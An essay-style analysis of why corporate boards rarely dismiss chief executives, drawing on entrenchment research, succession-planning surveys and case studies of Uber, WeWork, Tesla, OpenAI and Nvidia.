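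*CEOs and Firm Performance* (2025) uses records of every Hungarian company from 1992 to 2022. If researchers call a new chief executive "better" because the company's results were better in that person's years, luck alone will make many changes look like improvements. To measure this effect, the researchers invented changes of chief executive at companies where nobody had left, then compared the real changes with the invented ones. In that comparison, a better chief executive raised performance by 3 percent and a worse one lowered it by 2 percent.

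These effects are modest, but they come from all kinds of companies, most of them very different from OpenAI or Nvidia. The CEO effect is also a poor guide to indispensability, because it measures how much leaders differ from one another rather than how much each differs from the best available successor.

### What rare dismissals imply

Boards of the 500 largest American companies forced out about 2 percent of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006. Taylor (2010) built a model in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* to judge whether that rate was too low.

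The board in the model hires a leader of unknown ability and revises its opinion of him every year, based on profits and other signs, which in practice might include market share or how he spends his time. It dismisses him when the expected gain from a new leader exceeds the cost. Shareholders bear part of this cost through severance pay, search fees and disruption. Directors alone bear the rest, which Taylor calls entrenchment. This part includes the stress of the change and the loss of a friend or ally, and it is also high if directors care more about their own comfort than about shareholders.

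Nobody can observe the directors' private cost, so Taylor inferred it from their behaviour. He looked for the total cost at which boards in the model would dismiss leaders as rarely as real boards did. That cost was at least $200 million, most of it entrenchment. Taylor told Knowledge at Wharton that boards behaved as if a dismissal cost about $1.3 billion. Only $300 million of that was a real cost to the company, and the other $1 billion, or 77 percent of the total, was entrenchment.

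Suppose the directors believe a new leader would be worth $800 million more to the company. Shareholders would gain $500 million from the change after paying its real costs of $300 million. But a board that acts as if dismissal costs $1.3 billion will keep the old leader.

The model predicts that, without entrenchment, boards would dismiss 13 percent of chief executives a year instead of 2 percent, and shareholder value would rise by 3 percent. The gain is small for such a large increase in dismissals because boards already dismiss the worst chief executives. The extra dismissals would mostly remove people who were "bad but not horrible", and each would cost money.

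Taylor points out that shareholders may sensibly accept a friendly board to attract a talented chief executive, so he does not conclude that boards should dismiss six times as many people. If the job became much less secure, fewer people would want it, and those who took it might avoid risks. Entrenchment was lower after 1990, and close to zero in the larger half of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On his figures, the boards of those larger companies dismissed leaders about as often as shareholders should have wanted. Taylor suggests this is because their directors have more public reputation to protect.

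Some of the $1 billion may not be entrenchment. Taylor inferred the figure from dismissals that did not happen, so it includes every reason for holding back that his model leaves out, such as fear of a walkout. A board that sees a 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion through a walkout faces an expected cost of $1 billion, which shareholders would bear in full. The $300 million does allow for disruption, but that cost could be measured only at companies that changed leaders, and boards with the most to fear from a walkout would seldom have done so.

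Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, also found a high cost of changing leaders. He estimated that this cost lowered the median company's value by 4.8 percent, mostly because companies kept leaders who no longer suited them. His evidence supports the view that boards wait longer to replace leaders than is best for the company, but it does not establish why.

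### Departures that look voluntary

The 2 percent figure depends on what counts as a dismissal. Companies do not have to explain why a chief executive left, and both sides usually want the departure to look voluntary. Taylor did not count leaders who became chairman or retired with six months' notice, and he thought his rules probably missed some dismissals, according to Fortune's *Should more CEOs be fired?* (2011). Researchers who read private board minutes have found forced departures that no public source revealed.

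In *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, Jenter and Lewellen (2020) compared how often leaders left after bad results and after excellent ones, instead of classifying each departure. In their main estimate, leaders of the best-performing tenth of companies had a 7.7 percent chance of leaving in a given year, presumably for reasons such as retirement. In the worst-performing tenth, the chance was 18.7 percent. They attributed the difference of 11 percentage points to poor performance, and raised it to about 12 to include leaders whose poor performance would have led them to leave in a year when they would also have left for other reasons.

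From 1993 to 2011, 11.7 percent of chief executives of American listed companies left each year. The standard rules classify 2.8 percent of chief executives a year as forced out. Jenter and Lewellen found that poor performance caused 4.4 percent of chief executives to leave each year by their more cautious method and 6.4 percent by the other, or 38 to 55 percent of all departures. Earlier researchers had classified only 13 to 21 percent of departures as forced. Forced turnover has not risen much since, and averaged about 3 percent a year in American data that run to 2019.

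The gap comes from departures recorded as voluntary, which were twice as common at the worst-performing companies as at the best (13.7 percent a year against 6.8). The standard rules for classifying departures treat most people who leave at 60 or later as retiring, which makes long-serving leaders look much safer than they are. The rate of forced departures under those rules falls from 4.6 percent in a leader's second year to 1.0 percent after the sixteenth, but the rate of departures caused by poor performance falls only from 7.0 to 5.3 percent. The standard rules seldom record founders as dismissed, but founders left after bad results at least as often as other leaders did.

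Jenter and Lewellen conclude that entrenchment is limited. This seems to conflict with the evidence from deaths, which shows that share prices rose most when old, long-serving leaders died. Both can be true if boards eventually remove long-serving leaders who do badly but tolerate those who are merely worse than a successor would be. Founders were much less likely than others to leave for reasons unrelated to performance, perhaps because boards find it hard to remove them for anything except poor performance.

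Performance-induced turnover includes leaders who quit voluntarily and excludes those dismissed for their conduct. OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman would not count, because the board objected to his conduct while the company was thriving. Jenter and Lewellen's figures therefore measure how often poor performance ends a leader's tenure, but not how often a board forced out a leader who wanted to stay.

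Their work also weakens Taylor's estimate. If boards push out more people than he counted, a smaller cost would explain their reluctance. His model also assumes that a leader's ability never changes, so a result from four years ago should count as much as last year's. Real boards gave results from three years earlier about a third of the weight of the previous year's, and mostly ignored anything older. This makes sense if companies' needs change and leaders' strengths stop matching them. A bad year is then weaker evidence about the next decade, so boards would probably have good reason to dismiss fewer people even without entrenchment.

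### When boards misread the results

Boards sometimes blame leaders for events outside their control. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan examined 875 forced and 2,490 voluntary departures of chief executives between 1993 and 2009. Boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the whole industry's shares had done badly. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered fewer departures, they estimated that a fall in industry performance from the 75th to the 25th percentile raised the chance of a forced departure by about half.

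Directors may dismiss more leaders in bad times because they confuse bad luck with poor leadership, and so they may also overrate leaders who were lucky. But these dismissals could also be sensible, because a slump can reveal weaknesses that easy profits had hidden, or call for different skills.

Research on hiring by Mario Daniele Amore and colleagues, summarised in *Study finds that choosing a lucky CEO means bad luck* (2023), provides better evidence that boards overrate people. In less competitive industries, luck made chief executives more attractive to other employers, and they changed jobs sooner and earned more. The companies that hired them then performed worse and grew more slowly. These boards were judging outsiders, and directors know their own chief executive better. But they may also be fonder of him, and they have their own choice to defend.

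### What happens after a forced departure

Many companies that dismiss their leader after a bad year would have recovered anyway, as in the earlier bad-winter example. Researchers can allow for this by comparing each company with one that did equally badly but kept its leader. But directors know things about their companies that the accounts don't show, so the two companies may differ in ways researchers can't see.

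Suppose two companies that normally earn $10 million a year each earn only $4 million. At the first, the directors see that the chief executive is neglecting the business and dismiss him. At the second, the directors know that a factory fire caused the shortfall, so they keep their chief executive. The next year both companies earn $10 million. Without the dismissal, the first company would still have earned $4 million, but comparing the two companies makes the dismissal appear to have had no effect.

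The records can also make dismissal look less risky than it is. Boards are more willing to dismiss an executive when they have an excellent replacement in mind, perhaps someone already in the company, so the average result after a dismissal may be better than a board without a replacement could expect. Companies where staff would have revolted are also under-represented, because their directors often didn't call a vote.

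Share prices do not solve the problem. Jenter and Lewellen point out that once investors expect a departure, the price already partly reflects what they think the company will be worth under a successor. If a dismissal would raise the share price by 10 percent and investors already think it 70 percent likely, the announcement itself will raise the price by only about 3 percent.

Researchers learn more from removals that the board did not choose. Jenter and colleagues cite work by Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger on German companies that lost their Jewish executives to Nazi persecution. The companies' share prices, dividends and return on assets all fell. Performance had nothing to do with who lost their jobs, so this is strong evidence that removing capable people harms a company. But some firms may have lost several executives at once, and executives elsewhere were under the same threat.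 The harm was therefore more like that of a walkout by senior staff than that of a board replacing one person when it chooses.

### Valuable, overrated or awkward to remove

A board may keep a leader because he is better than any successor, because it wrongly thinks he is, or because the directors dread removing him. The directors may also prefer someone else but keep him only because the staff would leave with him. Low dismissal rates fit all four explanations, but other records could help distinguish them.

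| Why the leader is safe | What his sudden death would probably show | What the directors' private papers would probably show |
|---|---|---|
| He is better than any successor | Share price and later profits fall | High ratings that later results support |
| The board overrates him | Later profits hold up or improve | High ratings that rest on lucky years |
| Directors dread removing him | Share price and later profits rise | Low ratings, but no plan to act |
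| Staff would leave with him | Share price may rise if the staff stay | Low ratings, and worries about who would leave |

Deaths can show whether a leader was worth keeping, but not why the board kept him.

Changes in outside pressure could help test whether directors are mainly avoiding unpleasantness. If they are, they should dismiss more leaders when shareholders make inaction unpleasant too. Jenter and Lewellen found more forced and performance-induced departures around corporate scandals, campaigns by activist investors and large sales of shares by institutions. But a scandal also gives the board new information about the leader, so they could not tell whether directors had changed their minds or been forced to act. A better test would use pressure that reveals nothing about the leader, such as a new rule that makes every company's directors easier to replace.

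Board papers would be the most direct evidence, especially if directors rated the leader before results were known and recorded why they did not act. The report card that a Market Basket director wrote on Arthur T. Demoulas in 2024 is close to this kind of record. Researchers rarely see such papers unless a dispute reaches court, and a board that dreads the subject may never write anything down.

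## Is a successor ready? Surveys and board records

OpenAI's directors had an interim chief executive in place when they dismissed Sam Altman, but within two days she was working to bring him back. Apple's directors had John Sculley, who wanted the chief executive's job and kept it. These cases suggest that a board can credibly dismiss a leader only if someone able and willing can take over at once and staff and owners will accept that person.

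### How many boards have someone

In the spring of 2010, the executive search firm Heidrick & Struggles and Stanford University surveyed American and Canadian companies and received 140 replies, half from outside directors and most of the rest from chief executives and board chairs. *Do You Have A Plan For Finding Your Next CEO?* (Miles and Larcker, 2010) reports that 51.2 percent of respondents said they could not name a new chief executive "immediately (not on an interim or emergency basis)".

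Seventy percent of the companies had picked an emergency candidate, often the finance chief or the board's chair. But that person was a candidate for the permanent job at only 32 percent of companies. In the same survey, 64.5 percent of companies had not checked whether their internal candidates wanted the job and would accept it. Stanford GSB (2010) reported that 39 percent of respondents had no viable candidate inside the company, and that boards spent about two hours a year on succession. One director had asked the researchers whether the study was a "joke", since all boards already did some succession planning.

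The position looked slightly better by 2024. In its *Survey Analysis* (2024), the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) asked directors of American public companies whether they had identified a successor who could do the job effectively if the chief executive left tomorrow. Thirty percent said no and 10 percent were unsure, so at most 60 percent had someone. The 2010 figure was 48.8 percent, but that survey excluded interim appointments and included private companies. The share with an emergency candidate had barely changed, at 71 percent. At the end of 2025, directors ranked succession planning first among the board practices they most needed to improve in 2026 (NACD, 2025).

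These answers probably make boards look more prepared than they are, because nobody checks whether the person the directors have in mind could do the job. Naming someone is also much easier than finding out whether that person is willing, which may be why far more boards in 2010 had a candidate in mind than had asked the candidate about taking the job.

Directors may avoid discussing succession. PwC's *The CEO succession planning practices of top-performing boards* (2026) notes that some find the subject uncomfortable because raising it could suggest that they lack confidence in the chief executive. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey*, which covered about 600 directors of American public companies, some said their boards were not candid enough when assessing their own performance. Fit with the board's culture was rated very important in a new director by 81 percent, while only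 27 percent said the same of specialised expertise. A board that chooses people who fit in may struggle to discuss who should replace a popular leader.

The firms behind these surveys, Heidrick & Struggles and PwC, have the opposite incentive, because they advise boards and gain when directors worry about being unprepared. That incentive is more likely to affect which results they publicise than how directors answer. Stanford GSB (2014) also interviewed executives, who work with the candidates every day, and its results were bleaker. Only 25 percent of respondents saw an adequate pool of ready successors, though the study covered just 20 companies.

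### A replacement on the board

Company records show what boards did, which may differ from what their directors say. In *CEOs Under Fire*, Mobbs (2013) studied executives who sat on their own company's board and also on another company's. The outside seat suggests that other companies value the executive's talents, and these executives were more likely to become chief executive. When a board included one, a fall in accounting profits raised the chief executive's chance of dismissal more than at other companies, and the chief executive's pay followed the share price more closely.

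An alert board might both promote talented executives to the board and dismiss poor leaders, without one causing the other. Mobbs allowed for companies choosing their inside directors, and the results held. But an executive on the board can also tell the outside directors what is going wrong, so they may dismiss a failing leader because they know more, rather than because they have a replacement.

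Mobbs's measure also misses many possible successors. A survey by the Center for Executive Succession (2016) found that candidates for the top job were unlikely to sit on other public companies' boards, even when close to taking over. Mobbs's results therefore describe companies with an unusually visible replacement.

### What succession plans change

A larger study, *CEO Succession Roulette* (Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li, 2022), looked for written succession plans in 3,280 changes of chief executive at American listed companies between 1994 and 2010. It counted a company as having a plan if the company had disclosed one at least a year before the change and referred to it when describing the change. Only 12.9 percent of the changes met both conditions. The disclosed plans set out a procedure but never named a candidate, so a company could have an excellent plan without having a successor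 ready.

About 28 percent of all the changes were forced, but the chance of a forced change was 6.6 percentage points lower at companies with a plan. Boards appointed an interim chief executive in about 20 percent of all changes, and the chance of this was 7.1 points lower at companies with a plan. These companies also had steadier share prices in the new leader's first year, and their new leaders tended to last longer.

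A prepared board can dismiss fewer people and still be tougher on failure, so fewer forced departures can be consistent with the idea that readiness makes dismissal easier. Suppose two groups of 100 companies each have 20 failing chief executives. Boards in the first group dismiss six of the 20 and nobody else. Boards in the second dismiss five of the 20 and five others who were doing well. The first group has fewer dismissals, six against ten, but they follow performance more closely.

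Cvijanović and colleagues found some evidence of this pattern around a rule that took effect in December 2006, which required American companies to disclose more about the targets that determined executives' pay. At companies with succession plans, poor performance was linked to more forced departures both before and after the rule. At companies without plans, the link became stronger after the rule. The researchers concluded that boards with plans had been more ready to act all along. That is plausible, but fewer companies had plans, so a similar change among them would have been harder to detect.

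Again, good boards may do both. In the same data, plans were less common where the chief executive had served long or owned many shares, and more common where the board was independent. The researchers got nearly the same results when they compared 427 changes of chief executive at companies with plans against 1,103 at similar companies in the same industry and year. They could match companies on size and board independence, but not on the directors' diligence.

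The definition of a plan could also make plans appear to prevent forced departures. A board that dismisses its leader in a crisis may not describe the event as following its long-standing plan, and the researchers would then count the company as having no plan. They found that companies kept to their plans in virtually all cases, which would limit the error, but they could detect this only from the companies' own descriptions.

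They also checked for a more visible kind of heir, a president or chief operating officer younger than the chief executive. Having one made no detectable difference to how often changes of chief executive were forced or led to an interim appointment. This counts against the idea that any apparent heir makes a board more willing to dismiss a chief executive, although a younger president may not be capable of the top job or want it.

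In both studies, boards with a successor ready responded more sharply to poor results, which is one part of a credible dismissal. Neither study tested whether dismissals lasted, and both provide little evidence about whether the staff would have accepted the successor.

### When nobody is ready

Ken Lewis, the chief executive of Bank of America, announced on 1 October 2009 that he would leave by the end of the year, and the bank had no succession plan. *CEO succession planning* (2010) reports that its shares fell 10 percent during the search, up to 15 December, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, rose 7.6 percent. Uncertainty about the successor may explain some of that gap, but the bank was still recovering from the financial crisis, and other news could have moved its shares.

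Comparisons across many companies are also hard to interpret. A company in trouble may attract few good candidates, so poor results can cause a slow search as well as result from one. A search may also be slow because the board is being careful.

Still, about one in five leadership changes in Cvijanović's data led to an interim appointment. Not all of these changes were dismissals, but they show that boards often replace a leader before finding a permanent successor. The rule is therefore too strict if it requires a permanent successor on the first day, because an interim leader may be enough, as at Nvidia.

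### How leaders keep boards unprepared

A leader who wants to keep the job has good reason not to help with succession. Still, in 57 percent of the changes that Cvijanović and colleagues studied, the departing leader stayed in another role to help with the handover. Business Standard's opinion column *Why boards fail at succession planning* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it claims that the only succession planning that happens is done by the chief executive, "to ensure that no successor emerges".

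A chief executive has reason to fear capable deputies. *Power dynamics within top management* (2002) examined dismissals in which an insider took over, at 387 large American companies, and found that other senior executives frequently played an important part. The simplest defence is to drive them out, as Bismarck did with the independent statesmen in his ministry. The board may not object, because each departure can look like an ordinary disagreement.

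Leaders can also make themselves harder to replace by having many people report directly to them. If forty executives each run one-fortieth of the company, none of them learns to settle disputes between factories, sales and research, because only the leader does that. A leader can have an innocent reason for this arrangement, since fewer layers of management may speed up decisions, but it still leaves the board without an obvious candidate.

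A leader can also control what the directors see. If the chief executive gives every presentation, the directors cannot tell which deputy did the work or how that deputy handles hard questions. Market Basket's directors had asked to hear from department heads, without success. Miles and Larcker advise directors to meet candidates one to one and attend strategy workshops with them. They also advise boards to move executives who block a successor's path. One very large company moved three people out of its top team two years before a planned succession, and had three viable internal candidates by the time it took place.

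Directors also have to find out what their colleagues think. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (2017) models a board on which each director has only a rough private impression of the chief executive, and the chief executive can punish anyone who votes for a failed dismissal. Several directors on such a board might each want a change but say nothing. A routine yearly discussion of succession would let them compare impressions without anyone having to propose a dismissal.

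Boards that prefer to promote insiders can become more dependent on the leader, who usually decides which insiders get the experience they need. *A leadership gap looms in the Nordic and Benelux boardrooms* (Birchall, 2026) reports that this preference, along with long tenures, has left directors in northern Europe doubting whether their chief executives have the right skills. A leader can also leave the board unprepared without intending to. According to *The Case for Succession Planning* (Athitakis, 2026), Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not look beyond his own tenure. A founder who expects to stay for decades may see little reason to plan for a successor.

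### The trouble with a visible heir

Boards sometimes have good reasons to keep an heir out of sight. Chief Executive's *What is Wrong With CEO Succession?* warns that people trained to be chief executive may take a top post at another company instead of waiting. If three executives want the job and the board names one, it may also lose the other two and some of their staff before the leader has left. The heir and the leader may come into conflict too, since the leader's failures bring the heir's promotion closer.

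Secrecy does not prevent departures either. Stephen Miles, then at Heidrick & Struggles, told Stanford that rivals can easily lure away executives who do not know they are being considered as successors. Companies with succession plans were marginally less likely to lose other senior executives after a change of leader. This suggests that planning does not usually drive people out, but it does not show what happens when a board names an heir, because the plans did not name one.

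Openness helps in other ways. Gilroy reports that Craig Crossland, who studied share prices after sudden deaths, said large price swings would probably be smaller if investors knew more about who was next in line. Staff will also find it easier to accept someone they have already worked for. A board can get much of this benefit without announcing an heir, for instance by having a deputy run the company while the chief executive is on leave. Preparing two people would be safer still, because the board would have one left if a rival hired the other.

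### Four questions before a vote

A board that is thinking about dismissing its leader can test its readiness with four questions:

- **Named:** Has it chosen a particular person to take over the same day?
- **Competent:** Could that person run the company for as long as a search might last?
- **Willing:** Has the person agreed to serve, knowing why the leader is going, and to defend the decision in public?
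- **Accepted:** Will enough of the staff and owners work with that person?

Most surveys mainly cover the first test, whether the board has named someone. Suppose the person named has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the other three tests. If those chances are independent, the person has a 51 percent chance of passing all three. A board that assumes its named successor is ready could be wrong about half the time.

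Staff acceptance of a successor is the hardest to check, because asking the staff would reveal the plan. In 2025, Market Basket's directors asked a retired executive whether employees would walk out again, which gave them a partial answer. If the staff are certain to leave, a board may need a replacement team as well as a new leader, which is why TCW bought another firm.

The test is easier to apply in hindsight, but it is then partly circular, because the best evidence that staff accepted a successor is that they did not revolt.

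- **Apple, 1985:** Sculley passed all four, although many in Jobs's own division were unhappy.
- **OpenAI, 2023:** Mira Murati was named but not willing to keep Altman out, and the staff rejected her replacement, Emmett Shear.
- **Nvidia, 2026:** Colette Kress passed as an interim leader, but the board had nobody named for the permanent job.

Nvidia's shareholders seemed to accept Kress after some initial alarm. The shares opened 12 to 14 percent lower on the day Huang resigned but were down only about 4 percent around midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The board said it would consider internal and external candidates (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*). An outsider would have to win over staff who had worked under Huang for years, and an insider would need to show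 they could make the decisions he used to make.

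## Negotiated exits and partial loss of power

Besides keeping or dismissing its leader, a board without a reliable successor can take away part of his power, as Apple's board did when it removed Steve Jobs from his division, or persuade him to give up all of it on agreed terms.

| Measure | What the leader loses | What the leader keeps and could use to return |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one post or division | Control of that part's staff and budget | A place among the top executives, and time to lobby them |
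| Splitting the posts of chair and chief executive | Control of the board's agenda | Daily command of the staff, and of what the directors hear |
| Adding a deputy or monitor | The freedom to act unobserved | The final say, and chances to sideline the newcomer |
| Leave of absence | Daily control, for a while | The title, and everyone's expectation that he will be back |
| Moving up to chairman | Daily control | The board's agenda, and influence over the successor |
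| Resignation for pay | Every post | Friends on the staff, and any board seat the agreement does not cover |

None of these measures affects the leader's shares unless the agreement covers them too. A founder who gives up every post can still vote their shares and may still have the right to appoint directors.

### Uber: a resignation that left a way back

Travis Kalanick, co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, went through several of these measures in 2017. That June, after months of scandals over harassment and other misconduct, he took indefinite leave to mourn his mother and work on himself (IBTimes UK's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick resigns from embattled ride-sharing company*). On 20 June, two partners of the venture capital firm Benchmark brought him a letter in Chicago, where he was interviewing a possible deputy (TechCentral's *Behind the dramatic departure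 of Uber’s CEO* (2017)).

The letter came from five investors with about 40 percent of the votes. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) prints it in full. The investors wanted Kalanick to resign "immediately and permanently", fill two of the three board seats he controlled with independent directors, and support a board-led search for a new chief executive. They also wanted Uber to hire a qualified finance chief, which it had lacked for over two years.

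The five did not hold a majority of the votes. But Kalanick held only about 16 percent, so to win a shareholder vote he would have needed more than three-quarters of the 44 percent that neither he nor the five held. He resigned the same day, saying he did not want Uber to be "distracted with another fight" (Somerville and Menn, 2017, *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick resigns under investor pressure*). He kept his seat on the board.

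Within days, more than 1,000 employees had signed a letter asking Uber's board to bring Kalanick back "in an operational role". They made up nearly 10 percent of the staff, according to Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*. The comparable figure at OpenAI six years later was 97 percent. Although signing took only a company login, about nine in ten Uber employees had not signed. Few of the signers could have backed their request with shareholder votes, because most of Uber's staff held stock units without voting rights. The board did not reinstate him.

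Kalanick's seat on the board caused more trouble than the letter did. Benchmark sued him in August and explained why in a message to Uber's staff. *Read Benchmark’s Letter to Uber Employees Explaining Why It’s Suing Former CEO* (Marinova, 2017) reproduces the message. Benchmark said that he had agreed in writing to change the rules for appointing directors but never signed the amendments, and that he was still involved in running the company. It also said that the search for his successor had at times seemed designed to create "a power vacuum in which Travis could return". Kalanick's spokesperson called the lawsuit "riddled with lies", and several other shareholders asked Benchmark to give up its own board seat.

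Uber hired Dara Khosrowshahi as chief executive, and the directors prepared to vote on reducing Kalanick's power. Just before the vote, Kalanick used his disputed right to fill two board seats, appointing Ursula Burns, a former head of Xerox, and John Thain, a former head of Merrill Lynch. Khosrowshahi told staff that the appointments were a "complete surprise" (Fortune (2017)).

On 3 October the board, including both newcomers, voted unanimously to abolish super-voting shares and to expand from 11 seats to 17 (Los Angeles Times, 2017). Kalanick's share of the votes would fall from 16 to 11 percent. In return, he got the board to drop a clause that would have barred him from becoming chief executive again, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Searches For Harmony*. The changes depended on a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank, and Benchmark agreed to end its lawsuit if both went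 through.

Another new rule protected Khosrowshahi. Until Uber sold shares to the public, at least two-thirds of the directors would have to approve any new chief executive (The Citizen's *Uber board trims power of former chief Kalanick*). That meant 12 votes on a board of 17, so even with Burns and Thain on his side, Kalanick would need nine more directors. On the old board of 11, he would have needed only three more for a simple majority. The clause Kalanick had negotiated away would have added little to this protection.

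Khosrowshahi was still running Uber in early 2019 and had hired a finance chief, so Kalanick's exit had lasted. But it took fifteen weeks after Kalanick resigned to agree on the limits to his power, and the company had no permanent chief executive for much of that time.

### WeWork: paying a founder who controls the votes

Adam Neumann, co-founder of the office-rental company WeWork, was harder to remove because his super-voting shares let him control shareholder votes. By October 2019 WeWork's attempt to sell shares to the public had failed, and the company was weeks from running out of money. SoftBank, already its biggest backer, agreed to provide $6.5 billion and take a stake of about 80 percent. Neumann stepped down as chairman and chief executive.

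The agreed terms were generous. SoftBank would buy up to $970 million of Neumann's shares, pay him a consulting fee of $185 million over four years and lend him about $500 million to refinance another loan (Fox Business' *WeWork’s Adam Neumann to get extra $50M payout in SoftBank settlement*). Neumann had to give up the shares and repay the loan, but the promise to buy his shares was itself valuable because they might have been worth very little without the rescue.

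Neumann's votes were worth paying for even if nobody thought WeWork needed him as a manager. If he had refused to give up control, the company might have collapsed, and he would have lost a fortune too. He had the same bargaining position as Hart and Moore's entrepreneur, though his power came from entrenchment rather than skill. The consulting fee was less than 3 percent of the money SoftBank was putting in, a small price if it made the rescue possible.

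WeWork was preparing to dismiss thousands of its staff, and dozens of them said in interviews and on the company's message channels that they were angry about the payment to its departing leader (Fortune, 2019). A payment that gets a leader to go quietly can therefore damage the staff's trust in the people who take over.

In April 2020 SoftBank dropped its plan to buy the shares, and a committee of WeWork's directors said it would consider suing (Fortune (2020)). The dispute went to court in Delaware, and the parties settled in February 2021, just before the trial. *The WeWork And SoftBank Saga Is Over* (Ali (2021)) reports that Neumann would sell $480 million of shares, about half the original amount. SoftBank would also pay him $50 million for legal fees and another $50 million for a promise not to compete, and give him five more years to repay a $430 million loan. He had to stay away from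 WeWork's board for a year.

That May, WeWork disclosed that the settlement had also given Neumann an award of shares, worth more than $245 million if the company's new plan to go public succeeded (Bloomberg's *Adam Neumann’s WeWork Exit Package Expands With $245 Million in Potential Stock*). With the payments and the share sale, his total came to about $825 million. He therefore lost much less from the revised deal than the halved share sale suggests, especially as he presumably kept the shares that SoftBank no longer had to buy.

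### Tesla: losing the chair but not the job

In Elon Musk's case, the pressure came from a regulator. In August 2018 Musk, then both chairman and chief executive of Tesla, tweeted that he had "funding secured" to buy out its public shareholders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and offered a settlement, but Musk blocked it. On 27 September the SEC sued him for misleading investors and asked the court to ban him from running any public company. Tesla's shares fell 14 percent. Two days after the suit, Musk accepted terms that were worse for both him and Tesla than the first offer, according to *Tesla Had a Generous Offer to End the SEC Probe* (Laursen, 2018).

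Under his settlement with the SEC, Musk had to step down as Tesla's chairman within 45 days and could not return to the post for three years, but he remained chief executive (WHYY's *Elon Musk settles with SEC, agrees to step down as Tesla chairman*). He and Tesla each paid $20 million. Tesla also had to appoint an independent chair and two new independent directors, and to supervise Musk's public statements. Tesla's shares jumped on the next trading day (Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk, SEC settle fraud charges*).

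The fall and recovery in the share price suggest that investors badly wanted to keep Musk, although they may also have feared a long court case. A ban would have hurt the shareholders the SEC was trying to protect, which may be one reason it settled for less. But the threat was credible enough to make Musk give up a post his board had let him keep.

The settlement probably changed little about who ran Tesla. Musk kept his shares and his authority over the staff. The ban on his chairing the board ended in 2021, but Robyn Denholm still chaired it in 2025, when she urged shareholders to approve his pay award. A board that fears losing its chief executive will find it hard to restrain him, whoever chairs it. Supervising his public statements fit the original complaint better than the ban did, because those statements had harmed investors.

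### What boards pay for a quiet exit

Neumann's package was exceptional, but boards often pay departing leaders more than they owe. Yermack (2006) studied 179 chief executives who left Fortune 500 companies. More than half received severance pay, and the average package was worth $5.4 million. Employment contracts required only a small part of this money, and boards chose to pay the rest.

Dismissed leaders received more than those who left voluntarily. An earlier draft, *Golden Handshakes* (Yermack, 2004), covered 164 departures. Packages for dismissed leaders averaged $7.1 million, against $4.5 million for the whole sample. Procter & Gamble, for example, ousted Durk Jager in 2000 after 18 months in which its share price fell. It paid him $9.5 million for future consulting and a promise not to compete, and praised his "loyal and distinguished service". A shareholder resolution the next year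 called the package "obscene".

Boards may pay to stop an angry former leader from suing, revealing secrets, criticising the company in the press or obstructing the successor. Or they may be too friendly with him. To separate these explanations, Yermack looked at how share prices moved when companies disclosed the packages. Prices fell by an average of 1.9 percent when the leader had left voluntarily. When the board had forced him out, the average fall was only 0.2 percent, which could easily be chance.

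The payments are too small to explain the larger fall. At a company worth $10 billion, a 1.9 percent fall is $190 million, many times the typical package. Investors probably took a gift to someone who was leaving anyway as a sign that the board was weak in other ways. They did not draw that conclusion when the board forced a leader out, though only about a quarter of the departures in the draft were forced.

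Goldman and Huang, in *Contractual Versus Actual Severance Pay Following CEO Turnover*, separated the severance that contracts required from what boards added. About 40 percent of departing chief executives at S&P 500 companies received extra severance, averaging $8 million, or more than two years' pay. The extra pay was associated with weak boards when the executive left voluntarily, and with especially poor performance and high debt, which makes a long fight more dangerous, when the board forced the executive out. The published version, *Contractual vs. Actual Separation Pay Following CEO Turnover*, found that shareholders gained from the extra pay only in forced departures.

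Such a payment can be worthwhile. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and a walkout would destroy 60 percent of that, as in the earlier example. Paying $8 million makes sense if it lowers the chance of a walkout by more than 1.3 percentage points. But a policy of paying the leaders who could do the most damage also rewards them for being dangerous. A chief executive who expects $8 million for going quietly has less reason to fear dismissal and more reason to appear likely to resist it.

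### The former leader in the boardroom

Many boards replace a chief executive but let him stay as a director. *CEO Turnover and Retention Light* (Evans, Nagarajan and Schloetzer, 2010) treats this as a third option between keeping and replacing him. It examined 358 changes of chief executive at American listed companies between 1998 and 2001, and in 130 of them (36 percent) the former chief executive stayed on the board for at least two years. *Big baths around turnovers* (2023) counted 440 such cases in 1,227 changes between 2003 and 2014, also 36 percent. The practice has continued, and NACD Directorship (2025) reports that nearly half of the chief executives who had recently left S&P 500 companies became executive chair, usually for six to 18 months.

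Companies that kept a former leader on the board tended to choose successors with less bargaining power, often younger insiders who had never been a chief executive. Evans and colleagues found that these companies' shares did worse over the next two years if the former leader was not a founder, but they found no clear effect for founders. Keeping the former leader on the board may not have caused the poor returns, because the non-founders who stayed tended to be powerful, and a board too weak to remove them may have made other mistakes.

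In Chief Executive's *When Is it Wise to Retain Former CEOs on the Board?*, Schloetzer describes how such an arrangement can go wrong. Michael Ruettgers handed over the data-storage company EMC to Joseph Tucci in 2001 and became chairman. He kept attending weekly operations meetings and expected Tucci to consult him on key decisions. When Tucci wanted to shorten a 28-day product test, Ruettgers made him prove it was safe, which took six months. The shorter test halved the cost. The board eventually backed Tucci, but Ruettgers remained chairman until 2006.

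*When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2012) found the same pattern in 181 successions at technology companies. New leaders whose predecessor stayed on as chairman sold fewer businesses, moved less money between activities and replaced fewer executives. Among companies whose shares had done well before the change, 30 percent of the top team departed in the first year if the old leader was chairman, compared with 46 percent if he had left. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between the companies, but the effect remained after adjustment.

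While their predecessor remained, new leaders could still hire executives and buy companies, but they struggled to undo his work. They undid more of it after he left. His presence also held back large improvements in performance more than it prevented large declines. Quigley and Hambrick had not predicted this, and it may not apply in slower-moving industries. Few of the successions were forced, so a leader who resented losing his job might be more obstructive than these predecessors were.

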